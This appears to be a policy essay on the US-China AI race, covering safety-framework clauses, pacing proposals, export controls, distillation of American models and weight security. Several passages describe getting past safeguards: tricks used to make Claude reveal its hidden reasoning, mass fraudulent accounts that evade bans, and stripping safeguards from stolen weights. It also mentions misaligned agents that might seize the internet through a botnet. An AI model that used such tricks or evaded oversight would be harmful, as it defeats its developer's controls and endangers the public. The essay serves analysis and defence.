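OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has its own competitor clause. If another developer builds or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for that capability. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

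In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended some measures to the industry as a whole and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not list conditions like OpenAI's.

OpenAI's clause lets the company make a limited change to its safeguards after a rival has acted carelessly, but they can never be weaker than that rival's. People who make the China competition argument often reject any restraint because they fear what rivals might do.

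### Is the rival Chinese?

None of these clauses names a country. Anthropic writes of "competitors" and "other relevant AI developers", OpenAI of another frontier developer.

The nearest competitors of a leading American company are usually American. If Anthropic built a highly capable model first, OpenAI or Google would probably end its lead well before a Chinese company did. Chinese competition would therefore seldom determine whether Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead still applied. But its promise to match careful competitors applies only if all its close competitors are careful, so one without strong safeguards, whether Chinese or American, could release Anthropic from it.

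China matters more to OpenAI's clause, which can apply even if the other developer is behind OpenAI. A Chinese open-weight model that reached the High level in biology without good safeguards would be an obvious trigger, since anyone could download it.

The clauses are therefore about competition in general. An American law could remove much of the problem they describe by binding the nearest rivals at once.

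### The pacing letter and Amodei's three steps

Developers have discussed pausing together for years. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early GovAI paper, examined how they could do so if one of them found that a model had sufficiently dangerous abilities. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in which, according to IFP, they asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They did not ask America to slow down alone.

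In September Amodei took up the idea in his essay on pacing the frontier. After the Hugging Face attack, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of similarly misaligned agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives outside experts, such as the non-profit METR, continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
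- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedded evaluators, and that Altman soon promised OpenAI would admit them too. A developer gives up little by taking this step alone, because evaluators by themselves slow nobody down. Their purpose is to let others check later promises. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

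Democratic coordination would be harder. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of it are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law, for instance, restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. A speed limit agreed among companies at home would also still be unilateral with respect to China.

Amodei combines his offer to China with pressure. He wants tighter chip controls and, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports, measures against unauthorised copying of models. This pressure may make an agreement harder to reach. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci doubts that Beijing will negotiate after Amodei has called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". Falcucci suggests stressing what both countries stand to lose, as the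 Soviet-American talks on limiting strategic weapons did.

Falcucci's point fits the race model, in which lower enmity reduces the danger. But enmity in the model means how much a team actually minds losing, and politer language would change that only if it reflected or built some trust.

Alberto reports that China's state-run Global Times dismissed Amodei's essay as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The criticism is aimed at the chip controls as much as at pacing, so it is unclear whether Beijing would refuse a slowdown without those controls.

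A modest slowdown may not need Beijing's agreement at all if, as *America First* suggests, Chinese progress depends heavily on American models.

### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September, two weeks after rejecting a slowdown, Trump signed an accord on superintelligence with the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company.

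Under the accord, rival American companies agree to checks but not to any limit on speed. Because it does little to hold them back relative to Chinese companies, it is hard to oppose on grounds of competition with China. Its auditors could overlap with Amodei's evaluators, but the accord is voluntary, so a company can leave when it becomes inconvenient.

Talks with China had meanwhile resumed. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress urged both governments to use their September dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the American side announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing called the second of these an AI dialogue.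 The governments planned another exchange by November.

An incident channel lets one government warn the other about an escaped model or a cyberattack before the other mistakes it for a deliberate act, but it doesn't oblige either government to hold back. Trump opposed global regulation in a speech in Shenzhen on 19 November, which suggests that he did not mean the talks to lead to binding limits soon. The talks could still produce the information that conditional restraint depends on.

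### Checking a promise to go slower

Suppose that each side does better by racing whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma above, and that if either is caught cheating, the deal ends at once and both race. If inspectors discover cheating with probability *d*, a cheat can expect 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*. A side that keeps its promise gets 3. Cheating is therefore the worse choice once *d* is more than one third, so inspectors need not be perfect. They would have to be better if the reward for mutual restraint were smaller or the reward for racing ahead alone were larger.

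Some promises would be easier to check than others. A very large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. Automated AI research, which the letter's signatories most want to pace, is harder to spot, because from outside a data centre an experiment that improves a model looks much like ordinary use of the same chips. An inspector would probably need to see records of what the chips were doing.

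Embedded evaluators would see such records, but someone who can confirm that a company is not secretly improving its model may also learn how the company trains it. In an agreement between rival countries, neither government is likely to give the other's inspectors that much access. Evaluators from a trusted third country, or methods that reveal only whether a company has stayed within a limit, might reduce the problem.

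Armstrong and colleagues give another reason to limit what inspectors reveal. In their model, teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. They did not study what happens when teams can check one another's precautions, as a safety agreement would require. An inspector who confirmed the precautions without publishing test scores might therefore do more good than one who reported everything.

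The American lead makes slow detection of Chinese cheating less dangerous for America. If American developers held back completely while Chinese ones secretly worked at full speed for four months, a lead of 6.5 months would shrink to 2.5. China has no such margin, because any American cheating would put it further behind. Beijing therefore has at least as much reason as Washington to insist on inspection, although it is likely to see inspectors as spies.

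Both governments would need time to build and test verification methods. IFP recommends that Washington use its talks with Beijing to prepare these methods and write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid gains in AI ability. It also recommends that national AI institutes develop the necessary technical skills together. Neither country would have to slow down before starting this work.

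## Export controls as another way to keep the lead

Premise 5 is that America has no way to keep its lead with fewer downsides than avoiding restraint. The most obvious alternative is export controls, which since 2022 have limited sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

### What the controls cover

Export controls require a seller to get a licence, which the government can refuse. The chip rules depend mainly on total processing performance, or TPP, which combines how many calculations a chip does each second with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia has designed weaker chips for China, such as the H20, to fit under the limits.

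Controls on machinery limit how many chips China can make for itself. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019, according to 80,000 Hours. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, very fast memory that feeds data to the processor. The American government banned its sale to China in December 2024.

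| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington restricts sales to China of advanced chips and many chip-making machines |
| October 2023 | Chip limits extend to deliveries in other countries for companies with headquarters in China |
| December 2024 | Washington bans sales of high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing, which the Trump administration declines to enforce from May |
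| August and September 2025 | Washington allows H20 sales, then Beijing bars its companies from buying them |
| January 2026 | Washington starts considering sales of the much stronger H200 case by case |
| August 2026 | Beijing lets a limited number of H200s into the mainland |
| November 2026 | Washington restricts the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China |

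The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell. Trump announced the change of policy in December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the number that went to American customers, and a 25% tariff on chips passing through the United States on the way to China.

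Beijing held back most of the H200 chips. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The following month, Beijing approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland.

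In November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

### Amodei's reply to DeepSeek

After DeepSeek released R1, many people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success instead made them even more "existentially important" than they had been a week earlier.

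Amodei's argument depends on what companies do when training gets cheaper. In a passage from *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Willison quotes, he explains that better designs and new hardware constantly "shift the curve", so a given level of ability costs less. He argues that companies do not keep the savings, because a smarter model is worth so much that they spend the money on training one. Each chip therefore becomes more useful, and a country with more chips can do more with the same discovery.

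Suppose America has 16 units of compute and China has one, and a new method doubles what each unit can do. If both use the method, they have the equivalent of 32 units and two, so the ratio stays at 16 to one. If only China has it, the ratio falls to eight to one. DeepSeek published its methods, which supports Amodei's view, but his argument would be weaker if Chinese companies started keeping their discoveries secret.

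Amodei wanted to protect the lead by tightening export controls, and this argument does not require a developer to cut safety work. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he discussed updating the controls as well as DeepSeek's willingness to produce information about bioweapons. His company, Anthropic, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections that May. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but Amodei had called for stronger controls before R1 came out.

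### Evidence that the controls slow Chinese developers

Chinese executives have said that a shortage of chips holds them back. According to the New York Times opinion essay *Trump Is Helping China Realize Its Dream of A.I. Dominance*, DeepSeek's chief executive called access to chips the company's biggest obstacle in 2024. The essay adds that DeepSeek reportedly tried and failed to train a new system on Chinese chips in summer 2025, and that it later blamed limited computing power for trailing American models. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November 2026 rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

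Executives who want the rules lifted may exaggerate the harm, and a company that has fallen behind may use chips as an excuse, but production estimates support their claims. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) compares chips by their equivalent in B300s, Nvidia's top Blackwell model.

| | American companies | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.67 million | 40,000 to 146,000 |
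| 2026 (forecast) | 6.89 million | 62,000 to 160,000 |

Huawei's output is 1% to 4% of America's in 2025 and 1% to 2% in 2026. Analysts estimated that only 5% to 20% of its AI chips came out of the factory usable, compared with a likely 60% to 80% of Nvidia's Blackwells. The institute expected China to make enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for only 55,000 B300-equivalents. Every Huawei AI chip known to have been taken apart had a processor from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled before the rules tightened.

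These forecasts date from October 2025, and the institute supports strict controls. James's 2026 report that Chinese-made chips dominated the Chinese market does not contradict the forecasts, because Beijing was keeping out most foreign chips.

Chris McGuire went further in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, calling chip controls the only American policy that could slow China's AI progress. "Only" is too strong, because American developers could also try to stop Chinese companies from copying their models.

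### How Chinese companies get American chips anyway

About two-thirds of China's AI computing power will come from American chips by the end of 2027, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of these chips are sold legally. In 2026 Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally used for games and design, which fall just under the export limits.

Some advanced chips reach China through smuggling. One network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips, replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that banned B300s turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. Since 2024, American officials have also been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*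 (2026).

The Indian Express reports that researchers have also found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models that suggest the developers trained them on Blackwell chips. Those patterns cannot show that anyone smuggled the chips, because a model trained on rented Blackwells abroad would presumably have them too.

Renting is the largest channel through which Chinese companies get access to advanced chips despite export controls. Tencent has a deal to rent advanced chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses Nvidia's best chips in Norway. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. They carried their training data in suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives, because sending that much over the internet could have taken months. They planned to fly home with the trained model.

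Renting Chinese companies time on chips in other countries appeared to be legal. The October 2023 rule banned exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not specify whether that covered renting, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule did cover renting.

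The November 2026 rule directly addresses chip rental. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese-owned companies. That is roughly 760 H200s, or 95 standard eight-chip servers, so the 300 servers in Malaysia would have been well over the limit if they held similar chips. Linked data centres count as one, and those already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Most sales of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer is American-owned.

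The rule depends on what sellers know, so Chinese companies may try to buy through intermediaries. But enforcement can work. After the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits for AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Scott Alexander notes on Astral Codex Ten that BIS gets only about $50 million a year for its work on chips, which experts consider too little to stop the smuggling.

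### Chip sales and safety costs compared

The Institute for Progress estimated how much new AI computing power America and China would each acquire in 2026 under different policies. It assumed that America keeps three quarters of the American chips that do not go to China. If no American chips were sold or smuggled to China, America would add the equivalent of about 5.17 million Nvidia B300 chips and China would add 167,000 from its own production, a ratio of 31 to 1.

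Suppose smugglers then move 4% of planned American output, about 276,000 B300-equivalents, to China. China's total rises to 443,000 and the ratio falls to 11.7 to 1. Smuggling such a small share of American output has this large an effect because China makes so few chips.

The table converts these ratios into months at the institute's rate of 3.25 months per doubling. The B30A, which Nvidia planned for China, is a version of the B300 with half the power. The H200 figures come from the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) and are based on a slightly different measure of computing power.

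| Policy in 2026 | American to Chinese compute added | Lead from compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| No sales or smuggling | 31 to 1 | 16 months |
| No sales, some smuggling | 11.7 to 1 | 11.5 months |
| B30A sales, cautious estimate | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months |
| B30A and similar chips, highest estimate | 1 to 1.1 | China half a month ahead |
| H200: no sales or smuggling | 21 to 1, up to 49 to 1 | 14 to 18 months |
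| H200: unlimited sales | 1.2 to 1, up to 6.7 to 1 | 1 to 9 months |

At Alexander's 2% estimate, safety rules would reduce a ratio of 11.7 to 1 to about 11.5 to 1, shortening the lead by about three days. If the true figure were ten times higher, they would shorten it by a little under a month. On the cautious estimate, B30A sales would shorten it by five months.

But Trump refused to allow B30A sales and limited sales of the H200. The United States approved ten Chinese companies to buy H200s. If each received 100,000, that would add a million chips, or about 250,000 B300-equivalents. Combined with the smuggling scenario, these would lower the ratio to about 7.5 to 1 and shorten the lead by about two months, roughly 20 times as much as safety work at 2% would. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would shorten it by about a month and a half if Chinese companies could use them.

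These figures are rough, and their effect on the lead would take time to appear because they count one year's new chips rather than each country's total. If copying always closed half of the gap, all the losses would be about half as large, so the comparison with the losses from safety measures would not change much. However, a six-month stop by all the leading American developers could reduce the lead by more than the H200 sales would.

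### The case against the controls

The main objection is that controls help China build its own chip industry. ITIF (2025), an American technology policy think tank, points out that Beijing barred its companies from buying Nvidia's chips soon after Washington allowed H20 sales. ITIF argues that Beijing preferred to support its own chipmakers even if their products were worse, so the American ban had been "achieving exactly what China wanted".

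That episode also weakens the case for selling chips. If Beijing protects Huawei whatever Washington does, allowing sales will not make China depend on American chips. The Institute for Progress adds that Huawei is limited by its manufacturing capacity rather than by demand, so losing some customers would hardly slow it down.

The objection is stronger over a longer period, because China could eventually make enough good chips of its own. Alexander thinks this is likely in the 2030s. Someone who expects the next few years to be decisive should therefore favour controls, while someone who expects decades of competition has more reason to worry about controls encouraging China to build its own chip industry.

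ITIF also notes that the H200 is not Nvidia's most advanced chip. But the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks the number of chips matters more, because a large cluster of slightly older chips can still train a leading model. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters ran mainly on chips from the H200's generation, Hopper, according to the Institute for Progress.

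Controls also take a market away from American companies. Huang argued in April 2026 that conceding China was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He wanted Chinese developers to keep using American technology, which would also have benefited Nvidia. The loss is small for now because American companies want more chips than they can get, so other customers would buy most of the chips that don't go to China. Amazon, for example, expects to run short of computing power in both 2026 and 2027. The loss would matter more if demand fell or if Huawei began selling widely abroad.

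Another worry is that controls make it harder to cooperate on safety. Days before Trump and Xi met in November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington enforced the rule on rented chips (Stanciuc 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). Xi still greeted Trump at the airport, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that China's account of their meeting did not mention AI chips. One friendly summit proves little, but the controls have not ended the talks. Washington could also offer to loosen the controls in return for Chinese limits on dangerous models. Trump has already suggested allowing Blackwell sales in two or three years.

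Some critics argue that a chip shortage makes Chinese researchers more inventive. Alexander replies that, by the same logic, strict safety rules should make American researchers more inventive, a conclusion these critics do not accept. He also doubts that Chinese models use compute more efficiently than American ones.

### Opposing safety rules but supporting chip sales

David Sacks opposed safety rules to protect America's lead over China, yet as a White House adviser he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. The New York Times, as quoted by Alexander, reported that he disliked the Biden administration's rule on worldwide chip sales and doubted the Washington consensus that such sales were bad for America. Nvidia's Jensen Huang also warned that China was close behind while asking to sell it more chips. If a lead of months matters, these positions conflict, because chip sales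 could shorten it by months, while most safety rules shorten it by days.

The best defence of selling chips to China is that the race is about whose technology the world uses. On that view, a safety rule that keeps an American product off the market and a chip ban that sends customers to Huawei do the same kind of damage. The government can also limit the harm to America's lead by selling only older chips in modest numbers. A White House adviser described this as the policy in October 2025, and the cap on H200 sales follows the same principle.

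AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a stricter version. America would sell only chips that perform about as well as those China already makes in large numbers, so Nvidia could compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers much they could not get at home. The H20 would qualify, but the H200 would not, because it has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C, China's best chip when the sales were approved. Huawei did not plan to match the H200 until late 2027 at the earliest.

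So the defence works for chips like the H20 but much less well for the H200. The defence also weakens the case against safety rules, because if market share matters more than having the most capable model, delaying a frontier model by a few weeks does little harm to America's position.

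## Copying American models through their outputs

Export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, but a developer can also question an American model and train its own model on the answers, which AI researchers call distillation. Preventing distillation would be another way to protect the American lead, so it is relevant to premise 5. Distillation also affects how much a lead is worth, because a follower that copies each new model benefits when the leader moves faster.

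### How distillation works

In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026) defined distillation as prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. A developer collects many tasks, usually in an area where the teacher is much better, such as coding. It sends them to the teacher, records the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains the student to produce the rest.

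A student model learns more from the teacher's reasoning than from its answers. Seeing only that the answer to a problem is 17 teaches it little about solving the next one, whereas a worked solution shows it each step. American companies therefore try to hide the full reasoning and show customers a summary.

In another method, the student attempts the tasks itself and the teacher grades its attempts. In Alibaba's tests on its Qwen3 models, a student trained this way solved 74.4% of the problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 55.0% for one that copied finished answers. The method used about a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning would have needed.

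A student can also gain abilities that the copied exchanges barely cover, because better reasoning helps with most tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports company research finding that distillation can help a model reach dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. Distillation does not copy the teacher's safeguards. Classifiers and account bans are part of the American company's service, so the student's developer has to build its own.

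Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, does not give the developer the other model's weights. The developer still needs chips, data and skilled people to train a model good enough to learn from those outputs. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress.

### Permitted and forbidden copying

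Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Makers of open-weight models also use distillation. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) gives the example of the Allen Institute for AI, which used it to develop Olmo 3. CNAS reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for large-scale extraction through unauthorised access, to develop models for a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. Unauthorised access includes using false credentials and getting around a provider's geographic limits.

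Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese developer breaks its rules just by using the model. American companies have also trained on rivals' outputs. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The CNAS definition would not cover that case, because xAI is American.

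Anthropic itself faces lawsuits from music publishers, who allege that it copied song lyrics without a licence to train Claude. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that one claim seeks over $3 billion. Anthropic's defence is fair use, an exception in American copyright law. Its complaint against the Chinese companies is less about the copying than about the fake accounts and stolen payment cards used for much of it.

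### The accusations

OpenAI was the first to accuse DeepSeek, saying in January 2025, shortly after R1 came out, that DeepSeek might have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models without permission. OpenAI was already working with Microsoft to ban accounts it suspected of distillation. In February 2026, according to Just Security, it told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs systematically.

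Anthropic published the first detailed figures that month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It accused Alibaba in June and named more companies in September.

| Accused company | Period | Exchanges that Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
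| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

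Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported an earlier count of 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two figures should not be added.

Anthropic identified the companies partly from internet addresses and other details of the requests. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

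Some of the requests are hard to explain except as attempts to copy Claude. Anthropic reported that Alibaba added the same instruction to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Claude normally returns only a coded reference to its full reasoning. DeepSeek and Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text.

Anthropic also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. It said Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days from customers who believed its Kimi model had answered. If the account is right, Moonshot sent an American company surveillance records of a single person, which had been uploaded by a customer probably linked to China's military.

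### Replies and outside evidence

None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai objects that American officials now treat a neutral technical practice as theft and a security threat.

Anthropic supplied nearly all the numbers and has an interest in them. It competes with the accused companies, and its June letter to two senators asked Congress to penalise them and close the loopholes that let them get American chips. Outsiders cannot inspect its logs. But Anthropic had little to gain in reputation by admitting that one company had made 151 million exchanges through accounts Anthropic was trying to block.

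The counts probably overstate the copying. The Chinese companies reached Claude through resellers known as transfer stations, which hide where a request comes from. Lawfare notes that students, professors, software developers and hobbyists in China use such services too. Anthropic says at least one network mixed distillation with unrelated requests. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much better the resulting models became.

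In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, supported the accusations. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies concluded that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

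But some dates in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek later updated both models, which might explain part of the list, but the advisory refers only to R1 and V3.

The agencies also concluded that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June 2026 and again from 1 July, and K3 appeared in July, so Moonshot would have had to work quickly. Anthropic's September report describes an attempt by Zhipu to distill Fable but none by Moonshot. Moonshot could still have bought Fable transcripts from a reseller. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other Claude exchanges that way.

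Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, examined Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 and found descriptions of how to distill leading models, including without permission. These papers do not verify Anthropic's counts, but they make it much harder to argue that American competitors invented the accusations.

### How much of the gap copying closes

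The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes roughly half of the gap, a figure 80,000 Hours also cites. The estimate is indirect, based on the 13-month lag expected from compute alone and the measured lag of 6.5 months.

The share therefore depends on both the lag and the American advantage in compute. The table shows it for three measured lags and two estimates of that advantage, using the institute's rate of 3.25 months per doubling.

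| Measured lag | Share of the gap closed at 16 to 1 | Share closed at 11 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 69% | 64% |
| 6.5 months | 50% | 42% |
| 8 months | 38% | 29% |

These shares also include everything else that helps Chinese companies do better than their compute suggests, such as talented researchers, the American papers they read, and chips that the estimates may have missed. *America First* points out that Chinese developers pioneered several techniques that American ones now use. If such causes explained half of the difference, distillation would close only a quarter of the gap on the institute's figures.

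Researchers could get a better estimate by training the same model with and without a teacher model's outputs and comparing the results. Anthropic says its research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but it gives no figures. "Roughly half" is a plausible upper estimate for distillation alone, and a quarter would not be surprising.

### Making models harder to copy

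American companies can ban accounts used for copying, but the copiers replace them quickly. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's main group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba shifted its traffic to a second group. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them and act against them together. It also uses classifiers to detect signs of copying, and asks customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity.

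Developers can also make the answers less useful for training. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new accounts from altering the earlier parts of a conversation, a common trick for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' suggestions for handling suspected copiers, including limiting how deeply a model reasons and switching the customer to a weaker model without telling them.

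These measures have drawbacks. If a company suspects the wrong customer, that customer pays for a good model and unknowingly gets a worse one. The agencies also warn that Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such tricks. And a developer cannot make its answers useless for training, because competitors can train their models on any answer good enough to sell.

The copiers also look for the models that are easiest to copy. Zhipu tried to distill Fable's hacking abilities but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards made its attempts less effective. It switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because its staff judged that those models had weaker safeguards. One company's defences may therefore only redirect the copying unless its rivals have good defences too.

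OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to share information about distillation, although Anthropic thinks competition law makes this harder. The State Department has told American diplomats to raise the issue with other governments. Export controls did not cover distillation as of June, when Osmonbekov (2026) wrote about the Alibaba accusation. Tighter chip controls would help indirectly, because a Chinese company needs chips to train on the outputs it has copied.

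Preventing even some of this copying could gain American developers more time than they lose to safety work. If copying closes 6.5 months of the gap, stopping a quarter of it would eventually add about 1.6 months to the American lead, twice the combined length of OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026. If copying closes only half as much of the gap, the gain would roughly equal those pauses. These estimates assume that the benefit of copying falls in proportion to the amount copied. That may be optimistic, because the first few million exchanges probably improve the copying model more than the last few million.

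### What copying does to the value of a lead

Copying reduces what American developers gain by hurrying. Suppose they work 20% faster for a year and release everything they make. If half of Chinese progress depends on new American models, Chinese developers speed up by 10%, and the American lead grows by 1.2 months instead of 2.4. On the same assumption, a company that skips a month of safety tests to stay ahead of China would gain about two weeks.

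Limiting access to a model should make it harder to copy. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected partners can use. It might have missed some, but a company can watch a small group of known customers much more closely than the general public. This protects less if another American company sells an equally capable model to everyone.

Copying can also be read as making any slowdown more dangerous, because China is always close behind. This reading is right that copying leaves a shorter lead when a slowdown begins, which allows only a shorter pause.

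Copying would also continue during a pause, and Chinese developers already hold a large stock of recorded answers. They use American models for more than imitation, too. Alibaba used Claude to help build the environments in which it trains its own models and to research new designs, and Zhipu used it to write training tasks and check solutions. It is hard to overtake a model by only imitating it, but a company that also uses the model for research can keep improving its own models without access to a newer one.

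The danger from copying should shrink as a pause goes on. The closer a Chinese model gets to the best American model on sale, the less its developer can gain by copying, and the more it has to rely on its own research and a much smaller supply of compute than American developers have. In a long pause, the American lead would depend on how fast Chinese developers could advance on their own.

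## Protecting model weights from theft

Stealing an American model's weights would give a Chinese developer the whole model, while copying the model through its outputs gives the developer only part of what it can do. Safety frameworks call for companies to guard their weights, mainly to stop criminals and terrorists from running a dangerous model without safeguards, but the same precautions keep out Chinese spies. Guarding weights therefore protects the American lead, whereas a pause uses up some of it.

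### What a thief would get

The weights are the product of a developer's chips, data and research. The American research organisation RAND explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief who had them would need only enough compute to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, meaning how its calculations fit together. Many engineers have to know the architecture, and a thief might work it out from the weights.

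Running a model costs far less than training one. RAND estimated that running one cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (words and parts of words), and it cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4. At that rate, $78 million would buy about 12 trillion words of output. Google DeepMind (2025) pointed out that a thief could remove most of a stolen model's safeguards.

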